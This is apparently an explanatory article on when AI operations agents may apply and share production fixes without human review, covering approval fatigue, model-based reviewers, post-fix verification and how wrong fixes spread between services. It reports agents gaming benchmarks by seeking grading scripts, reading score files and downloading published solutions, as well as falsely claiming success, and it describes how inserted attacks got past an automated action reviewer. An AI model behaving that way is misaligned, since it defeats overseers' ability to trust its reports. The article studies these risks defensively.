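In a hypothetical case, a fix is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, and waiting for review costs $6,000 (such as 20 minutes of an outage that costs $300 a minute). Review then stops a wrong fix in 1.2% of cases (0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012), so it pays only if a wrong fix costs more than $500,000 ($6,000 ÷ 0.012).

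Reversibility and blast radius affect the cost of a wrong fix. If the agent can undo the pool change within a minute of the first refused connection, the damage will probably stay far below the $500,000 threshold, and the agent should act without waiting for approval. Testing reduces the chance of error, and if it cuts that chance from 2% to 0.2%, the threshold rises to $5 million. If the service is quiet and waiting costs only $60, the threshold falls to $5,000, and a person should review almost any serious change.

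The chance of error is the hardest of these figures to estimate. If a fix has worked 50 times in a row, its true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. To be equally sure that the rate is below 2%, an operator would need about 150 uses without a failure, all on systems similar to the one where the fix will run next. A cq unit reaches full confidence after five confirmations, which is far too few to establish an error rate this low.

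The comparison also uses averages. A company that could not survive one $10 million mistake should pay for review even when review costs well above the average loss it prevents.

Sharing fixes changes the calculation because one bad record can affect many services. Suppose 40 services apply the same fix, and each loses $20,000 if it is wrong. No single operator has a reason to wait for review, since $20,000 is far below the threshold. But if the fix were wrong for all of them, the services would lose $800,000 in total. One review before promotion would save $9,600 on average (0.012 × $800,000) and delay the fix only once, at a cost of $6,000. Each agent would still need to check the preconditions.

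### Reviewers who approve by habit

The 60% catch rate is a guess, and the largest relevant experiment suggests a much lower rate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

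Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% once a tester had already answered 50 or more requests. Putting those rates into the invented example moves the threshold a long way:

| Share of wrong fixes the reviewer catches | Review pays if a wrong fix costs more than |
| --- | --- |
| 60% (the original guess) | $500,000 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | about $1.8 million |
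| 13.6% (all testers) | about $2.2 million |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $6 million |

A higher threshold doesn't make a fix safer to run without approval. If a wrong fix costs $2 million and the fix is wrong 2% of the time, each use carries an expected loss of $40,000, almost seven times the $6,000 cost of waiting for approval. A reviewer who catches 5% of the errors reduces that loss by only $2,000, so the approval step costs more than it saves. The operator needs a better check, and until there is one, an engineer should investigate the failure properly before anyone applies the fix.

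On-call engineers may well do better than the testers, because they usually know the service and will have to repair any damage. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not hurt anything they cared about. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with its own automated check. No comparable experiment on production fixes seems to exist.

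The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rates don't show that users were careless. In the invented example, a reviewer who caught 60% of the wrong fixes and refused no good ones would still approve 98.8% of all requests. To measure attention, an operator has to mix known bad fixes in with the real requests, as the researchers did, and make sure the bad ones can't run if approved.

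Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests. USENIX's *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of slides from a 2026 conference for reliability engineers, claims that human oversight "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. That is a practitioner's opinion, although the seeded test supports it for coding sessions.

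Users seem to review a whole plan more carefully than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of requests to run individual actions. Some may have rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught bad plans, but it does suggest that they read them. An agent should therefore ask for approval of a production fix in a single request that includes the failure, the evidence, the exact change, the values it read for each precondition and the way to undo the change. Asking separately about each of twenty commands would lead the reviewer to stop reading the requests.

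### Models as reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, another model handles most approvals. Read-only actions and edits inside the user's project run immediately. The model reviews all other actions, including shell commands, before they run. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic gave this reviewer model the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers, and the model blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught six that the model missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the model alone.

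The reviewer did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In tests reported in Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The review has two stages. The first is quick and errs toward blocking. Used alone, it missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, which removes most false alarms but lets more bad actions through.

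In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The same error could occur with an operations agent if the reviewing model treated "please get the timeouts under control" as permission for almost anything.

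Attackers can also get past the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The second round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the reviewer to known attacks.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations, or text an attacker has planted in a log, from influencing the review. But it also withholds information needed to assess a production fix. At Service B, the reviewer would see an agent raise one number from 50 to 200. Unless a rule blocked every production change, it would have little basis for blocking this one, because B's six instances and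 the database's cap appear only in tool results. Such a reviewer can judge whether an action is destructive or unauthorised, but not whether the repair is correct.

Even so, a quick automatic check can save reviewers' attention. Suppose the 89% and 0.4% rates held for 10,000 production fixes, of which 200 were wrong. The model would block 178 wrong fixes and about 39 good ones, leaving a person to review 217. If the person judged them all correctly and each wait cost $6,000, stopping each wrong fix would cost about $7,300. About four in five of the blocked fixes would be wrong, so the reviewer would have a reason to read them carefully. However, nobody has shown that either rate holds for production fixes, and the two rates come from different tests.

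Anthropic doesn't claim that the rates carry over. Both of its posts advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

### Choosing from a fixed list

An operator can also restrict what an agent is able to choose. Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, describe an IBM system that offers both a free choice and a restricted one. ResonAct repairs workflows in which several agents cooperate, such as processing a sales order, and does not repair servers. It works in five steps:

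1. **Measure.** ResonAct computes running figures from the agents' activity, such as how often they repeat calls to one another and how often each tool fails.
2. **Detect.** Each type of failure has its own rule, for example that a tool's failure rate has passed a set limit. The rule must hold for several checks in a row, so that a brief disturbance doesn't trigger a repair.
3. **Diagnose.** A language model reads the figures and the recent history, and describes the likely problem and its evidence.
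4. **Decide.** ResonAct settles whether to intervene, which agent or tool to target, what to do and whether to allow another attempt.
5. **Intervene.** It adds guidance to the agent's next prompt, such as an instruction to use a different tool or to stop retrying.

In the fourth step, ResonAct can either have a language model decide what to do in each case or use a fixed table that matches each recognised type of failure to a predefined, bounded action. It also falls back on the table when the model is unavailable or produces nothing.

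As with a scripted runbook, an engineer can read and test every entry in the table beforehand, but the table covers only the failures it lists. It limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis but can't prevent one.

Chintada and colleagues tested ResonAct on two workflows with two small models. The share of completed tasks rose by 4.8 to 10 percentage points in all four combinations. The researchers did not compare the two policies, so the results can't show whether using the table reduces that gain or prevents any harm.

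The false alarms are more worrying. ResonAct flagged between 42% and 73% of the runs that the researchers had labelled healthy. However, their failure label must cover more than unfinished tasks. For the sales workflow with IBM's Granite model, the published detection rates imply that about 70% of runs carried that label, yet the agents completed over 80% of the tasks even without ResonAct.

A false alarm in ResonAct does little harm, because the agent only gets an unnecessary hint. If the same alarm restarted a database, customers would notice. IBM has so far put only the detection part into a preview of its commercial product, and plans to test the repairs with pilot customers first.

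The two policies can work together for production fixes. A model can diagnose the failure and pick an entry from the list, while ordinary code enforces the entry's limits. An entry for full connection pools might let an agent raise the pool's limit without approval only if the code confirms the cause and the precondition. At Service A, which may grow to three instances, the code would allow any limit up to 166. A request for 200, the value in the original record, would go to a person for approval, and so would the same request at Service B.

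When an agent acts without approval, people still need to be able to check what it did. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends keeping a lasting record of every action an agent takes in *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026). The record should cover the inputs the agent received, the policies in force, the model version, the explanations it considered and rejected, the action and the outcome. For the pool fix, the record would include the instance count and the cap as the agent read them, the version of the list, the reason it ruled out slow queries, the new limit, and what happened to the timeouts afterwards.

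## Checking whether the fix worked

An alarm that clears after an agent raises a limit or restarts a service doesn't prove that the fix worked. The alarm tracks only one symptom, which can stop for unrelated reasons. Programmers can run a test suite and easily get a pass or fail, but Beckett (2026), a production engineer, writes in *A World Model for Operations* that operations have no equivalent. Whether a system is working depends on many measures and on when someone looks, and people usually learn of a problem through an incident.

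### Four explanations for a cleared alarm

Suppose Service A's timeouts stop ten minutes after its agent raises the pool limit from 50 to 200. Four explanations are possible, and each needs its own check.

| Explanation | What it could look like at Service A | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cause is gone | The pools were too small for the traffic, and now they are large enough | Wait for equally heavy traffic, or create it, and see whether the timeouts return |
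| Only the symptom is gone | A bug stops requests from giving their connections back, and the larger pool takes longer to fill | See whether busy connections keep rising while traffic stays level |
| The failure has moved | Another program on the same database can no longer get a connection | Compare errors and delays before and after the fix in every service that calls A or shares a resource with it |
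| The system recovered by itself | Traffic fell just after the change | See whether either instance has used more than 50 connections since the change |

The last check works because the number of connections in use shows whether the pool needed the higher limit. If neither instance needs more than 50 connections, the old limit would have been enough, and the fix did not cause the recovery. When a fix has no effect that can be measured this directly, the agent can apply it to one instance and leave the other unchanged for a few minutes under the same traffic. If both recover, something else ended the failure. This comparison makes some customers wait longer, and it is useless when the fix changes something the instances share, such as the database.

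Restarts often remove a symptom without fixing its cause. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop that only restarts programs can clear the alerts in 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark for operations agents, while leaving the defect in place.

A restart is especially misleading when a failure keeps itself going. In one scenario that Clark and colleagues built, a service gives up on a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes many requests time out at once. The retries add so much load that the overload continues after the shortage passes. Restarting the service clears the backlog, but if the retry settings stay the same, the next shortage can start the overload again. For failures like this, the benchmark keeps monitoring the system after the repair to check whether the failure returns.

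### How long to watch

The agent should keep watching until the conditions that caused the failure have come back. For a failure that strikes at random, a simple formula gives the waiting time. If the failure used to recur every T hours on average and the fix did nothing, then

**chance of no recurrence in t hours = e^(−t/T)**

Waiting three times the usual interval between failures reduces this chance to about 5%. A failure that happened about once a day therefore needs three days without a recurrence. One that happened once a year would need three years, so the evidence for its fix has to come from reproducing the failure, as in the tests before promotion.

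An agent can check the fix for a slow failure without waiting to see whether the failure recurs. A memory leak that takes nine days to crash a program won't show up in the error rate on the second day, but the agent can measure memory use directly. If memory use is still climbing at the old pace, the fix has failed. The monitoring period should also include a restart, because an agent sometimes changes the running system but not the file the system reads when it starts.

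For the pool fix, a reasonable schedule has three checks:

1. **After a few minutes,** the agent looks for refused connections and for new errors in other services. The result decides whether the change stays in place and whether a staged rollout may continue.
2. **After the next equally high peak,** it checks that the instances used more than 50 connections and that no requests timed out.
3. **After seven days of normal peaks and at least one restart,** it records a success.

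Until the third check passes, the agent should record only that the symptom ended. Seven days is a judgement based on the service's weekly cycle. No study appears to have measured how long an agent should wait before it records a success.

### How often agents' fixes succeed

The Washington team tested SDO on SREGym, a benchmark of 90 problems. For each problem, Clark and colleagues plant a fault in a live application on Kubernetes. The agent submits a diagnosis, repairs the system and reports that it has finished. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and whether the system is healthy, using measures such as the share of users' requests that succeed.

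The test covered four combinations of agent and model, with three runs per problem. A repeat of the test added noise, meaning short, unrelated disturbances that end by themselves. Each cell of the table gives the success rate without noise, then the rate with it, in per cent.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
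| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |

Stratus is a research agent built for operations, while Claude Code and Codex are coding agents. All three models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The difference between the last two columns implies that between 16% and 36% of the successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. An agent that saved such a repair to a store of fixes could pair a working remedy with the wrong cause. The true share of bad records would be lower, because some agents submitted a wrong diagnosis and then corrected it while repairing the system.

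Every combination diagnosed fewer faults correctly with noise. Clark and colleagues found that the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, even when it was one of the unrelated disturbances. The agents also did much worse on 13 new kinds of problem, including faulty disks and self-sustaining overloads. Even without noise, they correctly diagnosed the problem and repaired it in only 10% to 28% of those runs.

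#### Work left over after a repair

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and examined the system's state after the repair more closely. It tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 tasks each, with three attempts per task. The tasks included restoring power to a server, recovering a damaged database and correcting the settings of a connection pool.

| Type of check | Question | Passed |
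| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Does the system work now? | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| Durability | Does the repair last, for example through a restart? | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| Cleanup | Has the agent removed leftovers and closed the incident? | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, so that figure is weak evidence about agents in general. The best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, passed every check in 28 of 36 attempts (77.8%). On two of the 12 tasks, it never passed every check.

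One task reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre. Staff had rebuilt a server, and its new identity didn't match the one in a central registry, which blocked users from their data. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without comparing the underlying keys. Others corrected the keys but made a neighbouring server unreachable, so users still couldn't retrieve their data. The stronger attempts restored the service but left a marker showing the incident as still open. Only one of the 54 cleanup checks on this task passed.

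#### Figures from production

Benchmarks measure repairs of faults that researchers planted. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, collected 1,794 studies of reliability and scalability. Of the 1,003 that gave enough detail to tell how the researchers had tested their system, only 15.8% used production data or a production deployment.

The survey's figures for automatic repair in test environments range from 10.9% to 61.1%. The production figures include a 7.1% rate of agent-induced errors for a system called DualLane. Causing errors is a different problem from applying fixes that have no effect, so this rate can't be compared with the repair rates in SREGym.

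Every production report in the survey comes from the operator that built the agent. Balasubramanian warns that outsiders rarely replicate such results and that favourable ones are probably over-represented. The survey also found that tools for locating root causes are less accurate in production than in test environments. The survey is limited because Balasubramanian worked alone, relied on abstracts and used a language model to apply the selection criteria.

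### Failures that raise no alarm

In SREGym and InfraBench, the agent knows from the start that it has something to repair. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied whether an agent's own software would call it back when something new went wrong. Their experiment has five steps:

1. An agent writes a program that does a task without calling a model. It improves the program over repeated runs. In some versions, it also writes runtime checks, which are pieces of code that test the assumptions the program relies on.
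2. The researchers freeze the program and let it run alone.
3. They change the environment in a way that leaves the task possible. If the program keeps less than half of its original performance, they count a failure.
4. They record whether the program's checks raised an alarm in at least half of the runs.
5. They call the agent back for each failure, whether or not there was an alarm, and don't tell it what changed. They then score the repaired program.

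The tasks were two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), the survival game Craftax, a simulated service that needs the right number of instances each hour (service autoscaling), and AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that the program uses to compile a daily report. The main results come from OpenAI's Codex with the model gpt-6.1-sol.

| Task | Failures that Codex's checks missed | Silent failures that Codex repaired when called |
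| --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 52% | 69 of 77 |
| Service autoscaling | 64% | 37 of 37 |
| AppWorld | 89% | 55 of 55 |

The two columns cover different sets of failures because the repair counts include programs that had no checks. The checks missed 55% of failures in Kangaroo and none of the eight in Craftax. Some samples are small. The autoscaling figure comes from four programs and 25 failures, and its 95% interval is 29% to 92%.

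Weaker models also missed their programs' failures, and some struggled to repair them too. An alarm is therefore useful only if it reaches someone who can fix the problem. In service autoscaling, Qwen3.8-27B missed but later repaired 65% of its programs' failures. For Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, the shares were only 10% and 9%, because most of their repairs failed. Those two did better in AppWorld, where the shares were 69% and 77%.

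#### Why the checks missed so much

In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One of Codex's checks tested that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check had nothing to test, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

Production checks can fail in the same way. Suppose Service A's agent writes a check that every request reaching A gets a connection. If a routing error later sends all the traffic elsewhere, the check still passes, although A is no longer serving any requests.

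A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a program's count of successes fell below half its normal average, did better and missed only 8% of the autoscaling failures. A broader monitor, built from records of normal runs, missed none of them, but it also raised false alarms in 52% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. AppWorld is harder because the program can't observe whether its report is correct, and there the broader monitor missed 61% of failures.

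When the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. The AppWorld programs caught failures by comparing the answers from independent requests. With the same instructions, the three weaker models still missed between 84% and 100% of failures in AppWorld.

Cao and colleagues also estimated how much value is lost when failures go unreported, by replaying ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. If nobody called the agent, the failing autoscaling programs delivered 37% of their normal value. Calls triggered by the programs' own checks raised this to 56%, and a call on the day of the change raised it to 83%. With the original checks, a perfect repairer would have gained only about three percentage points over the real one. These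 were simulations with at most one repair each, but they suggest that an operator whose agent already repairs well should improve detection next.

### When a false success enters the shared store

If an agent records a fix as successful because the alarm cleared, the next agent treats that record as evidence that the fix works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an analysis of 95 failed runs, found that even within a single task, errors commonly spread when one agent passes a wrong belief to another and an agent then acts on it. The median distance from the original error to the visible symptom was five recorded hops. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error that the agents didn't use. A shared store can spread such beliefs between companies and over months.

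cq adds 0.1 to a fix's confidence score for each confirmation and subtracts 0.15 for each flag. Suppose agents confirm a fix whenever the alarm clears and flag it whenever the alarm continues. A fix that does nothing will then gain confidence, on average, if more than 60% of such failures end by themselves. If 80% do, ten uses will produce about eight confirmations and two flags, enough to raise a worthless fix from 0.5 to the maximum of 1.0.

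A store can prevent this by keeping the symptom separate from the verdict:

| What the agent found | What it records | Effect on the fix's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The alarm cleared, and no other check is complete | Symptom ended | None |
| The cause is gone, other services are healthy, and the failure stayed away when its conditions returned | Success | Confirmation |
| The system would have recovered without the fix | No effect shown | None |
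| The cause remains, or another service has started to fail | Failure | Flag |

The third row doesn't change the score, but it is worth keeping because the store can use it to measure how often the failure ends without help. An 80% success rate is meaningful only when compared with that figure.

### Checks that the repairing agent did not write

As with independent tests before promotion, a person or a separate agent should write the checks from the failure report, before seeing the fix. Otherwise the checks are likely to confirm only that the change is in place, for example that the limit still reads 200. SDO's health judge already separates checking from fixing.

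A few checks on results are better than hundreds of checks on details. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to track every type of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal runs. For Service A, the most important check is whether it completes as many requests as it normally does at that hour, which would also catch the routing error.

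The repairing agent should have no access to the checks, because an agent that knows exactly how it will be judged can satisfy them without repairing the system. Gao and colleagues reviewed logs of 16,511 commands and flagged only 22 in which agents looked for the benchmark's tests or grading scripts. In one case the agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its scores, and in another the agent twice downloaded the published solution.

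Operators can test the checks too, by breaking a copy of the system and seeing whether an alarm follows. They can also measure how often an agent falsely claims success. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that tasks with no valid solution are useful because any reported success must come from a shortcut. For example, an operator could switch off the database in a copy of Service A, give the agent access only to the pool settings, and ask it to end the timeouts. The agent should report that it can't end them.

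#### What independent checks cannot catch

An independent check can still accept a bad fix. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give two reasons: written requirements leave out some of what people want, and test conditions differ from the real world. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores and returns data. The new version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. Nobody had thought to write down that the program must store what users give it, and the test used predictable values, which the program could generate again when asked for them.

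Extra reviewers don't solve this problem if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. Having many tests doesn't guarantee safety either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a small personal-agent system that had 4,286 unit tests by June 2026 but also 22 published incident post-mortems.

Assumptions can also become false after a check has passed. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that works until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. At Service A, the pool fix could pass all seven days of checks and still cause a failure at the end of the month, when a financial report needs 150 connections to the same database and A's full pools would leave only 100.

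If nobody had told the person writing the checks about the month-end report, no check would have covered it. Krentsel and colleagues recommend using such failures to revise the requirements, assumptions and tests, with people keeping authority over high-stakes judgements. Here, the operator would add the report to the checks and rerun them on every service that had recorded the pool fix as a success.

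## Limiting how far a wrong fix spreads

By the time a month-end report exposes the flaw in the pool fix, agents may have applied it to dozens of services. The total damage depends on how the fix, or the mistaken belief behind it, spreads between systems. The table shows four routes, with invented examples.

| Route | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Many agents retrieve the same record | Forty agents raise their pool limits to 200 in one afternoon |
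| One agent's wrong output becomes another's input | An agent wrongly reports that a database has no connection cap, and B's agent sizes its pools accordingly |
| Two agents' remedies undo or trigger each other | A's agent opens more connections, and the database's agent closes them to save memory |
| Repeated use makes a record look better supported than it is | Five near-identical services confirm the fix, and B's agent treats them as five separate pieces of evidence |

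Attackers can use the same routes for a poisoned fix, but honest mistakes need no help to travel along them.

### One bad file on every machine

No public post-mortem appears to describe an outage that spread through a shared store of agents' fixes. The closest evidence comes from two large outages in the autumn of 2025. AI agents caused neither, but in each, ordinary automation spread a fault or made it worse before people could stop it.

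The simpler case happened at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file that lists its "features", the traits of a request that it considers. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to every machine on its network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

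Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025) traces the outage on 18 November to a change in database permissions, which made the query that builds the feature file return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 allowed by the software that read it. The software that routes customers' traffic failed when it tried to load the file.

Engineers were making the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but this did not protect the network because a file built from any part of the database went to all machines at once. Every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

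A shared store can have the same gap. An agent might apply the pool fix to the first service one instance at a time, but the fix isn't staged across services if every other agent can use the record as soon as that service recovers.

Errors began for Cloudflare's customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected a problem at 11:31. Engineers did not stop the distribution of new files until 14:24, nearly three hours later, and they sent out a good file at 14:30.

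Another outage on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan to prevent a repeat, both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, but not configuration changes. Many shared fixes, including the pool fix, are configuration changes too.

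### When agents build on each other's mistakes

A wrong fix can also spread as a claim that one agent passes to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own files, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

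No agent in any of the runs fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes rerun a calculation. In one kind of failure, an agent claimed to have no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have reached the web through a script. The other agents accepted the claim, and nobody tried again.

Agents could not always check a claim, because some claims concerned files that only the other agent could open. Most of the 488 scenarios involved legal documents, customer records or similar office work, while only 46 dealt with software engineering and ten with security incidents. Still, an agent that reads "the database accepts 500 connections" in another agent's report can usually query the database to check, and these runs suggest that it won't unless something forces it to.

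*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures how far a single error travels. The researchers plant a marked error in the instructions of the first agent in a team, then record the share of agents that have adopted it after each message. In teams that work as a chain, the error advances one agent at a time. Where several agents can repeat it to the same colleague, each repetition raises the chance of adoption. If every exposure independently had the same chance p of convincing an agent, the formula would be:

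**chance of adoption after k exposures = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If one exposure has a 20% chance of convincing the agent, five exposures have a 67% chance. The experiment puts the error in an agent's instructions, which the agent has good reason to trust. It measures whether agents repeat the error, not whether the error breaks anything.

#### Does a check between agents help?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In "independent" teams, agents worked separately, and a program joined their results without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the other two kinds, agents could debate each other, with or without a coordinator.

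The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. The difference in failed tasks was far smaller. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%. Agents in the independent teams never exchanged messages, so the 17.2 figure cannot measure errors passing from one agent to another. The amplification figure also did not significantly predict performance by itself once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other factors.

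Their count of factual errors is more relevant to a shared store. Teams that checked their members' work made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. A coordinator helped most with omissions, where an agent fails to use an already established fact that it needs. The omission rate was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. B's agent made this mistake when it ignored the number of instances.

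These results may not transfer to operations. Two of the six benchmarks, on web research and financial analysis, mainly ask agents to answer questions, and the largest reduction in errors (31.4%) came from the financial one. A wrong answer there doesn't change the system that the next agent works on. Terminal-Bench, which includes system administration, is the closest benchmark to operations. Single agents completed 34.4% of its tasks, independent teams 35.0% and centralised teams only 27.8%. With 20 tasks per combination, these differences are imprecise, but they don't suggest that a coordinator helps. The study's newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old.

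For a shared store, code that rereads the few numbers a fix depends on is probably better value than a coordinator that reviews everything.

### Remedies that trigger each other

In the other outage, at AWS, several automatic systems interfered with one another. It began late on 19 October 2025 with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DynamoDB relies on DNS, which turns a service's name into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes plans listing which load balancers (machines that spread traffic across servers) should receive requests. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

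AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* gives the following sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
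4. The clean-up deleted that old plan while it was in use. DynamoDB's main name in the region now led to no addresses at all, and no Enactor could apply another plan.

AWS attributes the fault to a hidden timing error in this automation. Engineers had to repair it by hand and restored the DNS information at 2:25 a.m. The wider disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer, partly because other automatic remedies reacted to it.

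One of these was a system that tests whether load balancers are healthy. It began using new servers before their network settings had arrived, so its tests failed on healthy equipment. It removed that equipment from service, returned it after the next successful test, and removed it again. The extra work slowed the tests, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36, and the healthy equipment came back into service.

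Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, also used a remedy that failed. It replaces a server when the server's credentials expire without renewal. AWS could not reliably launch new servers that morning, so the replacements stalled and customers could not use the affected databases. Replacing a server is usually a sensible fix, but it works only if a new server can start. An agent should check that one can before it removes the old server.

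Agents that share fixes could have a similar problem. Suppose A's database has its own agent, which finds a record of a fix for saving memory by lowering the number of connections the database accepts. It lowers the cap from 500 to 300 just after A's agent has raised the pools' combined limit to 400. The database starts refusing A's connections, and A's agent looks for another fix. Each agent sees its own symptom disappear for a while, so each might record a success.

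Operators can find such loops by recording what triggered each action. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) build a graph that links each agent's activity to the event that started it and the events it produced. They use the graph's shape to detect problems such as duplicated or stalled work while the agents are running. They report that this reduced errors, particularly on hard tasks with many agents, but they tested it on two kinds of task with checkable answers, not on production systems. Production agents also affect each other without exchanging messages, so an operator would have to log which recent changes could have caused each alert. Otherwise, the graph would not show the link between A's agent and the database's agent.

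### A one-instance trial at Service B

Staged rollout is the usual protection against a bad change, and Cloudflare now uses it for most configuration. Under its plan, the team responsible for a service defines the measures of success, the stages, and what happens if a stage fails. A failed stage triggers an automatic rollback. Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that it had finished this work and that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. It has not published a test of that claim. Changes can still be frequent with staging, since one Cloudflare system started more than 50 staged deployments in one week.

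An oversized file is easy to catch this way because it breaks each machine that loads it, including the first. The pool fix does its damage through a total that no single instance can show. Each of B's six instances that moves to the new limit raises the number of connections B can open by 150:

| Instances with the new limit | Most connections B can open | Compared with the cap of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
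| 0 | 300 | 200 below |
| 1 | 450 | 50 below |
| 2 | 600 | 100 above |
| 6 | 1,200 | 700 above |

The trial on one instance passes, even at the heaviest traffic. The next stage takes B over the cap.

When traffic is lighter, the failure comes later or not at all. If each instance needs 100 connections, every change adds only 50 to the number in use. B reaches 500 after the fourth instance, and the database starts refusing connections after the fifth. If each instance needs only 60, B uses 360 connections with all six changed, and the whole rollout passes.

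Waiting for refused connections is therefore too late. Before each stage, the deployment program should check whether B will meet the fix's precondition after that stage. If it also checks the final stage at the start, it will stop the rollout before the first instance changes.

Staging is most valuable for conditions nobody has written down, and a similar calculation can help there. The agent measures every shared resource it can see before and after the first stage, then multiplies the change by the number of instances. If one changed instance opens 50 extra connections, six will open about 300 extra, bringing the total to roughly 600. This works only if the trial runs under heavy traffic and the agent measures the right resource.

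A comparison of changed and unchanged instances can also mislead. Once the database has no free connections, it refuses new ones from any instance, including those that still have the old limit. An agent that saw both groups failing might conclude that the fix did not cause the failures. The test has to include the database's count of refused connections.

### How little a few successes prove

A fix that works on one service may still be wrong for the next. Let m be the share of systems that the fix doesn't suit. If an operator picks systems at random for n trials, then

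**chance that every trial succeeds = (1 − m)^n**

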